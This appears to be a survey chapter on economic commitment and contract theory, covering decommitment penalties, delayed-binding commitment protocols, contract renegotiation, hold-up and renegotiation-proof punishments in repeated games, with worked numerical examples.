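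Both sides can gain if the contract lets one of them leave for a penalty. Suppose Ana hires Ben to do a job for 45. Before the work starts, she will get another offer for the job, at a price equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If she releases Ben, he can expect to earn 40 elsewhere. Under a binding contract, she pays 45 whatever happens. Suppose they instead agree on a price of 49, and Ana can leave by paying Ben 9. Ben's own penalty is so high that he never leaves. Ben now expects 49 whether or not Ana leaves, because if she does, he gets the 9 and expects to earn 40 elsewhere. Ana leaves if the other offer is below 40, which happens 40% of the time, and then pays an average of 20 for the job plus the penalty of 9. Her expected cost is 0.6 × 49 + 0.4 × 29 = 41, so she saves 4 and Ben expects to earn 4 more than under the binding contract.

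Sandholm and Lesser use essentially this construction to prove that a leveled contract can improve on any binding one for both parties. The construction works if outside prices are bounded and one party's outside price has some chance of being better than the price the other expects.

When both parties may receive outside offers, each also has a reason to wait for the other to leave. In Sandholm and Lesser's main example, the buyer's outside price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and the seller's anything from 0 to 110. Ana, the buyer, therefore expects to pay 50 elsewhere, and Ben, the seller, expects to earn 55, so no binding price can satisfy both. But a price of 52.5 works if Ana can leave by paying 26.25 and Ben by paying 30. They decide simultaneously whether to leave, each knowing only their own outside offer, and if both leave, both pay.

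| | Ana's expected cost | Ben's expected income | Income minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| **Binding contract at 52.5** | 52.5 | 52.5 | 0 |
| **Contract at 52.5 with penalties** | 44.94 | 59.81 | 14.87 |

The contract protects Ana from paying 80 or 90 elsewhere and Ben from working for 10 or 20. Either can still pay a penalty and leave if an outside offer is good enough. An ideal arrangement, in which they left whenever that raised their combined payoff, would be worth about 20.15, so the leveled contract achieves most of the possible gain.

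Strategic waiting accounts for part of the shortfall. Suppose Ana finds an outside price of 24. Leaving would cost her 24 + 26.25 = 50.25, less than the 52.5 she owes Ben, so she would leave if she ignored his options. But there is an 18% chance that Ben will leave. If he does and she has stayed, she receives 30 from him, pays no penalty and can still take her outside offer. Staying therefore costs her about 42.0 on average, and leaving costs about 44.9. In equilibrium, she leaves only if her outside price is below 20.50, rather than 26.25, and Ben leaves only if his is above 90.24, rather than 82.50.

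Both agents may therefore keep a contract that each would be better off leaving. Suppose Ana's outside price is 24 and Ben's is 85. Each would do better by leaving, even if the other didn't, than by keeping the contract, but each waits for the other to leave and the contract stands. Had either left, their combined payoff would have been 61 higher. They could fix this by agreeing to cancel, much as parties to legal contracts revise them by mutual consent, but contracts like theirs are meant to spare agents a second negotiation.

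If agents announce their decisions in turn, the first has even more reason to stay, while the last can do what its own offer justifies. Without a trusted third party to collect the decisions, each agent would like to announce last, because if the other has left, it can say that it is staying and collect the penalty. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that each agent send its decision in encrypted form and release the key only after receiving the other's encrypted decision.

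An agent's mistakes can also affect its partner. Ben's decision to leave depends on how likely he thinks Ana is to leave first, so if he misjudges her outside offers, he may leave or stay at the wrong time and change her payoff. Ana may need to guess what he believes before she can tell which contract to sign. This problem does not arise if only one side's outside offer is uncertain.

Sandholm and Lesser report that Mitsubishi applied leveled contracts to an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan. The best evidence here of measured gains comes from a simulation. *Automated Negotiation with Decommitment for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Cloud Computing* (An, Lesser and colleagues, 2010) modelled a market in which buyers rent bundles of computing resources from several sellers. The agents negotiated both prices and penalties, and buyers held two sets of agreements at once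 in case sellers backed out.

The total gain to buyers and sellers was about 13% higher than under either auctions run by each buyer or fixed prices like those of Amazon's cloud service, and 11% higher than when a central buyer ran auctions for everyone. One likely reason is that an auction can commit scarce resources early to low-value tasks, whereas a seller that can pay to leave may switch to a buyer who values its resources more.

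These percentages do not isolate the value of being able to withdraw, because the negotiating agents also bargained back and forth, while those in the auction and fixed-price systems did not. A smaller share of buyers completed their tasks under negotiation than under some of the cheaper alternatives, and its advantage shrank when buyers started very early, since sellers had longer to back out. The market was too complex for An and colleagues to find equilibrium strategies, so they wrote rules of thumb for their agents. They tried several other rules, such as holding one or three sets of agreements, and found no improvement, but an agent that learned its own strategy might do better.

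An and Lesser (2011) point out in *Negotiation Over Decommitment Penalty* that earlier systems usually used externally set penalties for withdrawing from a commitment. In their cloud simulation, letting the agents negotiate the penalties themselves gave a higher total gain.

### Commitments that bind only after a delay

A penalty can also rise over time, so that a contract is easy to leave at first and harder to leave later. Sandholm and Lesser suggested this to stop agents endlessly leaving and rejoining contracts. The "boomerang" protocol, proposed to limit the damage from commitment races, is an extreme case. An agent can withdraw a commitment at no cost for a fixed period after publishing it, but then the commitment binds completely. In Chicken, a steering wheel thrown out of the window would fly back once, giving the driver a last chance to catch it.

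The protocol needs a shared platform, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that records when each commitment appeared and enforces it later. Before the period ends, each agent submits a cryptographic hash of its final decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Nobody can read the decision from the hash, but once the decision is revealed, anyone can check that it matches. An agent's decision may depend on another agent's decision only if the other agent's commitment becomes binding first.

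Suppose Ana and Ben are playing Chicken. If neither swerves, both get −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −20 and the other gets 10. Ana publishes a commitment to drive straight, and one second later Ben, who has not yet seen it, does the same. If these commitments were irrevocable, they would crash. Under the protocol, Ben can submit the decision "withdraw if Ana keeps hers". Ana committed first, so her decision cannot depend on his. If she keeps her commitment, his is withdrawn and he swerves.

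Ben has good reason to choose this. If Ana withdraws, he gets 10 whether or not his decision was conditional. If she doesn't, he gets −20 with a conditional decision and −100 with an unconditional one. He can never do better by refusing to yield, so Ana can be fairly confident in keeping her commitment. The delay also gives agents time to discover that their commitments are incompatible, which may be hard to see outside a simple game.

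However, this does not end the race. Ana got 10 and Ben got −20 because she published one second earlier, so both still have a reason to publish before they have thought much. They may even have more reason than before, because a hasty commitment is less dangerous. Each of them used to lose 100 in a clash, and now the slower one loses 20.

The protocol keeps decisions hidden to help confine the race to the start. If agents could reveal them early, each would hurry to show that it had already decided to stand firm. The rules therefore let anyone who learns a decision before the deadline cancel the commitment behind it. An agent could still get round this by announcing its decision and paying a trusted proxy to submit it in secret. If Ben did so, Ana would have to decide whether to believe him. She gets −20 if she withdraws, and expects 10 − 110*d* if she stands firm and Ben holds out with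 probability *d*, so she does better to withdraw if *d* is greater than 3/11, or about 27%. Ben could therefore benefit from a reputation for holding out regardless, even though acting on it never helps him within a single game.

An extension of the protocol shifts some of the bargaining to the deadline. Once Ana and Ben see that Ben will have to swerve, he might propose that they both stop, that he publicly declare her the braver driver, and that he pay her 1. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would get −1 instead of −20. To make such deals safe, the extension lets Ana make her withdrawal depend on whether Ben later goes through with the deal. But she can also refuse his offer, and because he would gain 19 from it and she would gain only 1, she has a strong reason to wait for a better one. If she waits too long, there may be no time for another offer.

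*Partially revocable commitments in a negotiation with a deadline* (Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina) cites a 1993 result by Fershtman and Seidmann that irrevocable commitments combined with a fixed deadline produce a "deadline effect", in which the parties put off agreement until time has almost run out. A bargaining protocol could set an earlier cut-off for new offers to make clear which offer was the last, but the parties could then hold out until the cut-off instead.

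Getting agents to adopt the protocol may be the hardest condition to meet. The rules restrain only commitments made on the platform, so agents must find it easier or more credible to commit there than elsewhere. The rules would not apply to an AI that rewrites its own goals before meeting a rival. Agents that already expect to win commitment races also have little reason to join, so the protocol would probably be easier to introduce before anyone knows which agents are likely to win.

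### Revising conditional commitments round by round

Parties that meet repeatedly can start with modest commitments and replace them over time. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) analyses such a mechanism for problems like climate treaties, where no central authority can enforce an agreement but each country can bind itself through its own laws.

In each round, every player submits two statements of the form "I will contribute this much if the others contribute at least that much". The mechanism selects a set of contributions that fits at least one statement from each player, choosing at random if there are several. If there are none, everyone falls back on business as usual, an equilibrium in which all contribute too little. The mechanism then rewrites everyone's statements to match the outcome and publishes only the new versions, which become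 the starting point for the next round.

Players need two statements to propose something better without risking the current arrangement. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 10 units, and each receives 0.75 for every unit either contributes. If neither contributes, each keeps 10. If both contribute 4, each has 6 + 0.75 × 8 = 12. Ana would like both to contribute 6, which would give each 13. If she could make only one statement and changed it to "6 if Ben gives 6" while Ben still offered 4, their statements would not match and both would drop back to 10. With two, she can repeat "4 if Ben gives 4" and add the new offer. If Ben makes no matching offer, they stay at 12.

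Oechssler proves that if players adjust their statements in a certain way, the process eventually settles on efficient outcomes. This can happen even if players know nothing about each other's preferences, and even if some don't care what the others contribute. The result applies to games in which larger contributions never hurt anyone else, and which have a poor equilibrium and another outcome that is better for everyone who cares about others' contributions.

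The result also assumes that players treat the revised statements from the last round as a forecast of what others will do next. They must choose only statements that would leave them no worse off if that forecast were right, and avoid any new offer that others could use to make them worse off than they are now. Every statement that passes these tests must have some chance of being chosen, so that players eventually find matching improvements. Oechssler acknowledges that this may take a long time in some games.

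Far-sighted players might behave differently, because the possible efficient outcomes divide the gains in many ways. From the point where both contribute 4, the process could end with both contributing 10, which gives each of them 15. It could also end with Ana contributing 7 and Ben 10, which is also efficient but gives her 15.75 and him 12.75. A far-sighted Ana might refuse to offer more than 7 and wait for Ben to accept. If Ben held out for equal contributions, they could remain at 4 for a long time. The assumption that players are short-sighted rules this out. Oechssler defends it with evidence that people in repeated public-goods experiments tend to respond to what has just happened, but that evidence may not apply to governments or capable AI agents.

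The theorem does not apply to standard Chicken. The two equilibria in which one driver swerves are already efficient, so the drivers would not both agree to leave either one, and they disagree only about who should swerve.

Oechssler dates the paper 27 January 2026 and labels it "very preliminary". The practical evidence comes from related mechanisms, which he reports have worked in laboratory groups of up to 15 people. He also reports that he and a colleague used a variant in a fundraiser for Ukraine that raised more than €60,000. Each donor promised to give a chosen number of euros if at least that many people promised at least as much.

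## Renegotiating contracts

A penalty for leaving a contract protects each party from the other, but it does not stop them from changing the contract together. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) point out in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* that courts do not usually interfere when both parties agree to replace an old contract with a new one. A court normally enforces a contract because somebody complains of a breach, and nobody complains if both sides want the change.

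The parties could promise to pay an outsider a large sum if they ever renegotiate, but they could then buy him off, as with the third party to Schelling's bet. Dewatripont and Maskin, like Schelling, suggest there could be a market for outsiders with a reputation for refusing such offers.

A party to a contract may want protection even from a change that both sides will welcome. Dewatripont and Maskin give the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the test has served its purpose, and everyone would rather cancel it. If the pupils expect her to cancel it, they may not study.

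Models of contract renegotiation typically have the same order of events:

1. The parties sign a contract.
2. One or both of them invest or make an effort, which they cannot undo.
3. Somebody learns something new, such as what the goods are worth.
4. The parties may replace the contract with another that both accept. Otherwise the original stands.
5. The outcome occurs, and they carry out whichever contract is in force.

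The original contract has to motivate people at step 2, but the parties reconsider it at step 4, when that motive no longer matters. New information can also remove the reason for a contract's terms. For example, a firm may insure itself against a bad year. The insurer cannot see the firm's profits, so it pays only if the firm cuts more jobs than it would otherwise want to, which a firm in a good year would be reluctant to do. Once the cuts have shown that the year is bad, both sides gain by restoring some of the jobs. But if firms expect this, a firm in a good year can make brief cuts and claim the money too.

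A party can sometimes prevent a revision by making itself unable to carry it out. Suppose a bad project needs a loan of 1 this year and another 1 next year, and then returns 1.5. It loses money overall, but once the first loan is spent, the second brings in more than it costs. A lender with money to spare will therefore refinance the project, and people with bad projects will apply. A lender with no further funds cannot refinance it, and a new lender would know less about the project and might stay away. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this may help explain why centralised economies tended to keep unprofitable enterprises alive. They add that scattered lenders may also turn down good projects that take a long time to pay off.

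### Writing the revision into the first contract

A contract is renegotiation-proof if the parties would never jointly want to replace it later. According to the renegotiation-proofness principle, for any contract that the parties will later revise, there is a renegotiation-proof contract that leads to the same result. Anyone looking for the best contract therefore needs to consider only renegotiation-proof ones.

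The proof works by writing the revision that the parties expect into the first contract. Suppose Ana makes all the offers, and she and Ben both foresee that she will replace contract 1 with contract 2. If she offers contract 2 at the start, Ben faces the same final terms and can make the same choices. She could later gain by replacing contract 2 with contract 3 only if contract 3 was better for her and at least as good for Ben, whatever he privately knew. But then he would also have accepted contract 3 in place of contract 1, and she would have offered it instead of contract 2.

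This argument assumes that the parties can foresee the revision and describe it in a contract that a court can enforce. It also assumes that renegotiation leaves no gains unused. If bargaining could stall partway, the parties might still be able to improve on contract 2. Fudenberg and Tirole (1990) use the principle in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, and they warn in the 1988 working-paper version that their proof relies heavily on one party making the offers.

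Where these assumptions hold, the chance to renegotiate cannot help the parties ex ante, since they could have written any useful revision into the original contract. But it can hurt them, because some contracts work only if nobody revises them.

### Why hard work cannot be certain

Fudenberg and Tirole apply the principle to moral hazard, in which one party's behaviour affects the result but is hidden from the other. Suppose Ana hires Ben for a project that succeeds with probability 2/3 if he works hard and 1/3 if he takes it easy. She will see whether it succeeds but not how hard he worked. Ben dislikes risk, and a wage of *w* is worth log₂ *w* to him, so each doubling of his pay adds 1 to his payoff. Hard work subtracts 3 from his payoff and easy work subtracts 2. He takes the job if he expects a payoff of at least 0.

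If they could rule out renegotiation, Ana could get Ben to work hard most cheaply by paying him 16 for success and 2 for failure. Those wages are worth 4 and 1 to Ben. Working hard gives him (2/3 × 4) + (1/3 × 1) − 3 = 0, and taking it easy gives him (1/3 × 4) + (2/3 × 1) − 2 = 0, so he is just willing to work hard. Ana pays 11.33 on average. If Ben worked hard, a sure wage of 8 would be worth as much to him, so exposing him to risk costs her 3.33.

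Once Ben has done the work, the risk no longer motivates him. If Ana is certain that he worked hard, she will offer him a guaranteed 8 and he will accept. But if he expects that offer, he does better by taking it easy, which gives him log₂ 8 − 2 = 1. So there is no equilibrium in which Ben works hard for certain.

Ana will leave the contract unchanged only if she is unsure enough about how hard Ben worked. Suppose the contract lets Ben choose, after working, between the risky wage and a sure wage of 4. He takes the risky wage if he worked hard and the sure one if he took it easy. Both plans give him a payoff of 0, so he is willing to choose his effort at random.

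At the renegotiation stage, Ana could offer a slightly safer version of the risky wage, 14.93 for success and 2.30 for failure. If Ben worked hard, he values this as much as the original, and it saves her about 0.62. But if he took it easy, he would prefer the safer version to a sure wage of 4. To stop him choosing it, she has to raise the sure wage to 4.29, which costs her 0.29. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that he worked hard, she expects to save 0.31 and lose 0.14, so she makes the offer. At 30%, she would expect to save 0.18 and lose 0.20, so she doesn't.

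The highest probability of hard work that leaves her with no profitable offer comes from Fudenberg and Tirole's general condition. With this utility function, it is

*x*/(1 − *x*) = *w*ₛ(*p*ₕ − *p*ₗ) / [(*w*₁ − *w*₀)*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)].

Here *x* is the probability that Ben works hard, *w*ₛ is the sure wage, *w*₁ and *w*₀ are the risky wages for success and failure, and *p*ₕ and *p*ₗ are the chances of success with hard and easy work. The right-hand side is (4 × 1/3)/(14 × 2/9) = 3/7, so *x* is 30%.

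If success is worth 40 to Ana and failure nothing, she expects 15.33 when Ben works hard and 9.33 when he doesn't. She expects 15.33 overall without renegotiation and 11.13 with it, while Ben expects 0 in both cases. The option to renegotiate therefore lowers Ana's expected payoff by 4.2, even though both would welcome the change afterwards.

In this example, renegotiation changes how often Ben works hard but not the wages that induce him to do so. Fudenberg and Tirole find the same for several types of utility function. For some less risk-averse agents, however, the employer may pay more than is needed to fill the job, because higher pay reduces the demand for insurance and so lets the agent work hard more often. They also show that nobody has to randomise deliberately. If employees differ slightly in how much they dislike effort, and only they know it, some will work hard and others won't.

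The result depends on who proposes the new contract. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, contrasts it with work by Ma (1994) and Matthews (1995), in which the employee makes the offer and the contract that would be best without renegotiation survives. If the employee asks for safer pay, the employer may suspect that he made little effort and refuse. Fudenberg and Tirole's conclusion still holds in this case if the contract must survive every equilibrium of the renegotiation, not just one.

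Evidence from actual pay is limited. Fudenberg and Tirole thought that executives' contracts fitted their theory, since many executives could choose how risky their pay would be. In 1980, 83 of the 100 largest American corporations had stock option plans, which let executives decide when to cash in their options, while only 14 had plans that restricted the sale of shares. But Fudenberg and Tirole called this a "casual impression", and companies may offer such choices for other reasons.

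Software contracts may avoid this problem. A program could take a private message from the agent, combine it with a coin flip, and disclose the exchange only when the contract pays out. In theory, this design can restore the outcome that Ana and Ben would have reached without renegotiation, and it needs no outsider to block changes. Existing cryptographic methods could keep the messages secret, but the design works only if they stay secret for as long as Ana can make a new offer.

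### Investments that a contract cannot describe

Ana and Ben's contract could depend on success because a court could check whether the project had succeeded. However, Tirole (1999) observes that many contracts are vague or silent on key features. Renegotiation can fill these gaps, but it can also discourage investment.

Kultti's (2005) lecture notes, *FDPE IO-Theory Part 2*, describe a buyer and a seller who cannot switch to other partners once they have chosen to deal with each other. Each can see what the other invests, but neither can prove it in court. This creates the hold-up problem, in which a party may invest too little because it expects to bargain over the returns after paying for the investment, and to lose part of them to the other party.

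Suppose Ana plans to sell Ben a machine that is worth 40 to him and nothing to her. She can spend 40 to improve it, which would make it worth 100 to him. The improvement adds 60 and costs 40, so it is worth making. But if they bargain afterwards and split the gains equally, she gets 50 with the improvement and 20 without it. She would be spending 40 to earn 30 more, so she doesn't invest.

A contract could set a price of 99 and let Ben refuse delivery. Ben can then refuse even an improved machine and offer to negotiate. Because the contract no longer requires a sale, they split the value equally and he pays 50. If they could not renegotiate, the contract would reward Ana for improving the machine, because Ben would pay 99 only for an improved one.

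Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, ask how far parties can fill the gaps in a contract by agreeing in advance on a procedure for revising the price. They conclude that the parties' ability to cancel the contract and negotiate a new one severely limits which revisions the procedure can produce.

### Designing the renegotiation

Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994), in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, are more optimistic, because they let the original contract shape the later bargaining. A well-designed contract typically lets the parties achieve both efficient investment and efficient risk-sharing. It sets the default that applies if renegotiation breaks down and gives one party all the bargaining power.

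In the machine example, giving Ana all the bargaining power, with no sale as the default, is enough to make the improvement worthwhile for her. She can charge 100 for an improved machine and 40 for an ordinary one, so spending 40 on the improvement raises her price by 60. Ben gains nothing from the sale itself, but he can ask for a payment when he signs the contract.

The default matters more when both sides invest. Suppose Ben may buy up to 10 tonnes of steel from Ana. Each tonne is worth 8 to him, or 10 if he buys better equipment. Her cost per tonne is equally likely to be 4 or 12, and they learn which only after he decides whether to buy the equipment. They should trade all 10 tonnes if her cost is 4 and none if it is 12. The equipment adds 2 × 10 = 20 half of the time, or 10 on average. Ben should buy it if it costs less than 10.

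A contract can give Ben exactly this incentive by making the default a sale of 5 tonnes at a fixed total price and giving Ana all the bargaining power. If her cost is 4, they renegotiate up to 10 tonnes. If it is 12, she pays Ben to release her from the sale. Either way, Ben ends up exactly as well off as under the default. Better equipment raises the value of his 5 tonnes by 10, which equals their average joint gain. Ana keeps the rest of the surplus, so she also has the right incentive to reduce her own costs.

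Ordinary contract terms can produce both features. Aghion and colleagues show that a specific-performance clause, which entitles a party to the agreed trade rather than just damages, can set the default. A penalty for delay can shift bargaining power, because in Rubinstein's alternating-offers model a party that loses more by waiting gets worse terms. The contract could also require Ben to pay a deposit that he gets back without interest, so each day of delay costs him money.

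The disagreement with Hart and Moore is partly about how much a contract can control later bargaining. Ben would like to drop the deposit clause once Ana has invested, but she has no reason to agree because the clause favours her. The design is less secure if bargaining power depends mainly on things the contract cannot change, such as who has other customers.

### Renegotiation as a fixed function

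Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, treat bargaining power as given. They describe renegotiation by a function *h*(*a*, *θ*), which gives the outcome the parties end up with when the contract prescribes outcome *a* and the state of the world, including everyone's preferences, is *θ*. Both parties know the state, but a court does not, so the contract can depend on it only through what the parties say or do.

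The function has three properties. The parties can predict its result, the result is always efficient even if the prescribed outcome is not, and nobody ends up worse off than under the prescribed outcome. The third property is the least controversial, since anyone can insist on the original terms. Maskin and Moore defend the second by arguing that if an improvement remained, somebody could propose it. They also want to know how much renegotiation limits contracts when renegotiation is most effective, and waste during renegotiation would only make punishments stronger.

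Here is a version of their first example, with payoffs added. Ana's payoff comes first.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome *a*** | 3, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Outcome *b*** | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| **Outcome *c*** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |

The parties want a contract that leads to *a* in state 1 and *b* in state 2. Without renegotiation, they can let Ben choose between *a* and *b*, because he prefers *a* in state 1 and *b* in state 2.

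In state 1, however, *b* is inefficient, since both parties prefer *a* and *c* to it. If they would renegotiate from *b* to *a*, the contract still works. If they would renegotiate from *b* to *c*, Ben will choose *b* in state 1 to get *c*, which gives him 3 instead of 2.

No other contract can fix this. Any contract has to determine what happens if Ana acts as if the state is 1 and Ben acts as if it is 2. In state 1, that outcome must not tempt Ben away from *a*, so it can't be *b* or *c*, which would both end as *c*. It must be *a*. But then Ana can act in state 2 as if the state were 1, and get *a* instead of *b*.

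The same reasoning shows why the machine contract fails whenever the parties split the gains from renegotiation equally. Any contract must specify what happens if Ana claims to have improved the machine and Ben denies it. If it requires a sale at some price, she gets that price whether or not she invested. If it requires no sale, they renegotiate, and she gets 50 with the improvement and 20 without it. So investing raises what she gets in a dispute by at most 30. Ben can force a dispute by denying the improvement when she has invested, and Ana can force one by claiming it when she hasn't. No contract can therefore reward her for investing by more than 30, and she needs 40. As Maskin and Moore put it, a seller cannot recover more than "fifty cents of every dollar" of the benefit she gives the buyer.

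A third party can remove this limit by allowing Ana and Ben to be punished together. Suppose Ana announces whether she has improved the machine. If she says no, Ben pays 40. If she says yes, he can pay 100 or challenge her. If he challenges her, the sale is cancelled and he must pay 65 to the third party, after which he and Ana can renegotiate.

If Ana improved the machine, Ben gets 0 by paying the price and 50 − 65 = −15 by challenging, so he pays. If she is lying, paying gives him 40 − 100 = −60 and challenging gives him 20 − 65 = −45, so he challenges. Ana then gets 20 instead of the 40 she would have earned by telling the truth. She therefore does best to be honest, so she receives 60 more if she invests.

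The outsider does not need to know anything about the machine, but he has to be honest. Otherwise, Ana could lie, wait for Ben to challenge her, and split the outsider's 65 with him. If her share were more than 20, she would gain by lying. The 65 cannot go to Ana either, because she would then have a reason to provoke challenges. A contract that required Ben to destroy the money would also fail, because he and Ana would agree to keep it.

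If both parties dislike risk, a lottery can replace the outsider. The contract could punish them with a large random payment between them, drawn before they have time to renegotiate. Maskin and Moore disagree about whether this is practical, and about whether fully rational parties could commit not to renegotiate. Maskin has argued that they should be able to, and Hart and Moore have argued against him.

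Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992), in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, find that parties can also achieve more with a contract if renegotiating it takes time. In the table above, if the delay in getting from *b* to *c* reduced Ben's payoff from 3 to 1.5, he would choose *a* in state 1 and the simple contract would work again.

Researchers also dispute whether a fixed function describes renegotiation well. Watson argued in 2002 that Maskin and Moore's approach overlooks "non-forcing" contracts, which leave the parties some choice over whether to trade. In reply, Serrano's *On Watson's Non-Forcing Contracts and Renegotiation* (2004) considers contracts that must work in every equilibrium. It shows that non-forcing contracts fail this test exactly when they go beyond Maskin and Moore's limits, because they then have bad equilibria as well as good ones. They therefore exceed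 those limits only if the parties settle on a good equilibrium.

### Negotiating until nothing is left to gain

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the employer can revise the contract once. But if Ben then chooses the risky wage, he reveals that he worked hard, and Ana would like to make him another offer. *Contract Negotiation and the Coase Conjecture* (Strulovici, 2016) examines what happens when offers can continue, though in its model a party has private information about its preferences rather than its past effort.

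In each round of Strulovici's model, one party, the principal, proposes any number of contracts, and the other, the agent, accepts one or keeps the current contract. Negotiations then end with probability *η*, in which case the current contract takes effect. Otherwise there is another round. If *η* is 1, the first offer is final and there is no renegotiation. As *η* approaches 0, the parties can revise the contract almost without limit.

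For example, Ana sells a product in three sizes to a buyer who may be keen or casual.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost to Ana** | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **Value to a casual buyer** | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| **Value to a keen buyer** | 8 | 16 | 22 |

The efficient size is medium for a casual buyer and large for a keen one. If Ana sells the medium size for 10, a keen buyer can gain 6 by choosing it, so Ana cannot charge more than 16 for the large size. If the two types are equally likely, her average profit is 8.5.

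She would do better to offer casual buyers only the small size, at a price of 6. A keen buyer would gain just 2 from buying the small size, so she could charge 20 for the large size and make 9.5 on average. But a buyer who takes the small size reveals that he is casual, and she would then like to sell him an upgrade to medium for another 4. Once keen buyers expect the upgrade, they too will start with the small size, and she can no longer charge 20 for the large one.

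Strulovici proves that, as *η* approaches 0, every equilibrium of his model converges to the same efficient outcome. In the example, Ana sells the medium size for 10 and the large size for 16. This result does not depend on how likely she thinks each type of buyer is, as long as she is not certain. If she could commit to her first offer, her best choice would depend on the chance that the buyer is keen. She would restrict casual buyers to the small size if that chance was between one third and five sevenths, and above that she would sell only the large size, at 22.

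The outcome is renegotiation-proof because no gains remain. Strulovici derives this property from a sequence of offers, whereas other models impose it from the start. He also finds that the principal's first offers are already nearly efficient, so there may be little renegotiation. A lack of revisions therefore does not show that renegotiation was difficult or unimportant.

The theorem covers two types of agent. It assumes that the principal makes every offer and that the two types differ in a regular way in how they value the terms. Under these conditions, renegotiation can improve efficiency while preventing the principal from profiting from a deliberately poor offer.

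### Contracts with outsiders that influence a rival

A contract with an outsider can also serve as a commitment against a rival, as the house buyer's bet did. Dewatripont and Maskin describe a model that Dewatripont published in 1988, in which a firm tries to keep a competitor out of its market by promising its workers high severance pay. This makes layoffs so expensive that the firm would keep production high even if the competitor entered, which may deter the competitor from entering.

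Suppose the competitor would earn 2 by entering if the firm then reduced its output, and lose 4 if it didn't. Reducing output saves the firm 2, so without a contract it would do so, and the competitor would enter. A contract with severance pay worth 5 to the workers, after allowing for the loss of their jobs, makes the firm keep its output high. But once the competitor has entered and cannot leave, the firm and its workers both gain by agreeing on layoffs with severance pay worth 1. If the competitor foresees this, the contract does not deter it.

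The threat may remain credible if the firm knows something its workers don't. Suppose reducing output would save the firm either 2 or 6, with equal probability, and the workers can make one offer to accept less severance pay. If they ask for 2, the firm pays in both cases. If they keep asking for 5, the firm pays only when it saves 6, so they expect 2.5. So they don't lower their demand, and the firm keeps its output high half of the time. The competitor's expected payoff from entering is (2 − 4)/2 = −1, so it stays out.

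This depends on the workers having only one chance to lower their demand. If the firm refused to pay 5, the workers would learn that it saves only 2 and would want to ask for less. Expecting this, even a firm that saves 6 might refuse at first. By the logic of Strulovici's model, private information should protect the contract less when renegotiation is quick and frequent.

Secrecy also weakens such contracts. Suppose the firm and its workers cannot renegotiate, but the competitor cannot see what they have signed. If the competitor expects a contract with high severance pay, it stays out, and the contract costs the firm nothing. If it expects no such contract, it enters regardless of what the firm has signed, and the firm is better off without one. Both situations are equilibria, so a secret contract can justify the competitor's belief that the firm will resist but cannot create that belief.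 When the two companies choose their output at the same time, a secret contract is even less useful, because it cannot influence the competitor's choice and may stop the firm from making its own best response.

*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) analyses two-stage games in which players can renegotiate their contracts with third parties. A later article, *Commitment without reputation*, extends the analysis to games with private information. It considers strategies for the second mover that a renegotiation-proof contract can support and that give her no reason to misuse her private information. If the first mover can see the contract, the second mover gets the best payoff that any such strategy allows, given that the first mover responds in its own interest.

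Even if the first mover cannot see the contract, the contract can support any equilibrium of the original game in which the second mover uses a strategy of this kind. Some of these equilibria rest on threats the second mover would not carry out without a contract. Several outcomes may then be possible, and which one occurs depends on what contract the first mover believes the second mover has signed.

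## Renegotiating punishments in repeated games

People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep an agreement without a court, because each can punish the other for breaking it. But many punishments hurt both sides, so after a breach both may prefer to skip the punishment.

Suppose Ana and Ben play this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma every week, with no fixed end.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
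|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ana defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both would defect if they played only once. In repeated play, they can agree to cooperate until somebody defects, and then to defect forever. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 next week. By defecting, Ana gains 1 this week and loses 1 in every later week. The loss is worth *δ* + *δ*² + … = *δ*/(1 − *δ*) today, which is at least as large as her gain if *δ* is at least one half.

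This plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by departing from it alone at any point, even after a breach. If Ben is going to defect forever, Ana should too. But if they agreed to cooperate again, each would get 2 a week instead of 1. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that it is inconsistent to believe both that the threat makes cooperation possible and that the players would never return to cooperation after a breach. If Ana expects a fresh start, she can take 3 this week and go back to 2 the next, so the threat no longer deters her.

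### Punishments that the victim wants to carry out

Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the future play it prescribes at one point is never worse for both players than the future play it prescribes at another. An equilibrium that starts with cooperation and punishes cheating with permanent defection fails this test, because both players would prefer returning to cooperation over carrying out the punishment.

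A one-week penance passes the test. Both players cooperate until one defects. The next week, the offender cooperates while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperation. If the offender refuses the penance, it is due again the following week.

Ana could cheat in a normal week or refuse to do her penance. Either choice affects her payoffs only in that week and the next. In a normal week, cheating gives her 3 now and 0 during next week's penance, while cooperating gives her 2 in both weeks. She cooperates if 2 + 2*δ* ≥ 3, or *δ* ≥ 1/2. During her penance, complying gives her 0 now and 2 next week, while refusing gives her 1 now and 0 next week. She complies if 2*δ* ≥ 1, which again means *δ* ≥ 1/2.

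Ben has no reason to let her off, since he gets 3 from her penance and would get 2 by forgiving her. If *δ* is 0.8, his average payoff from the start of the penance is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and hers is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. These are weighted averages in which later weeks count less, so a payoff of 2 every week averages 2.

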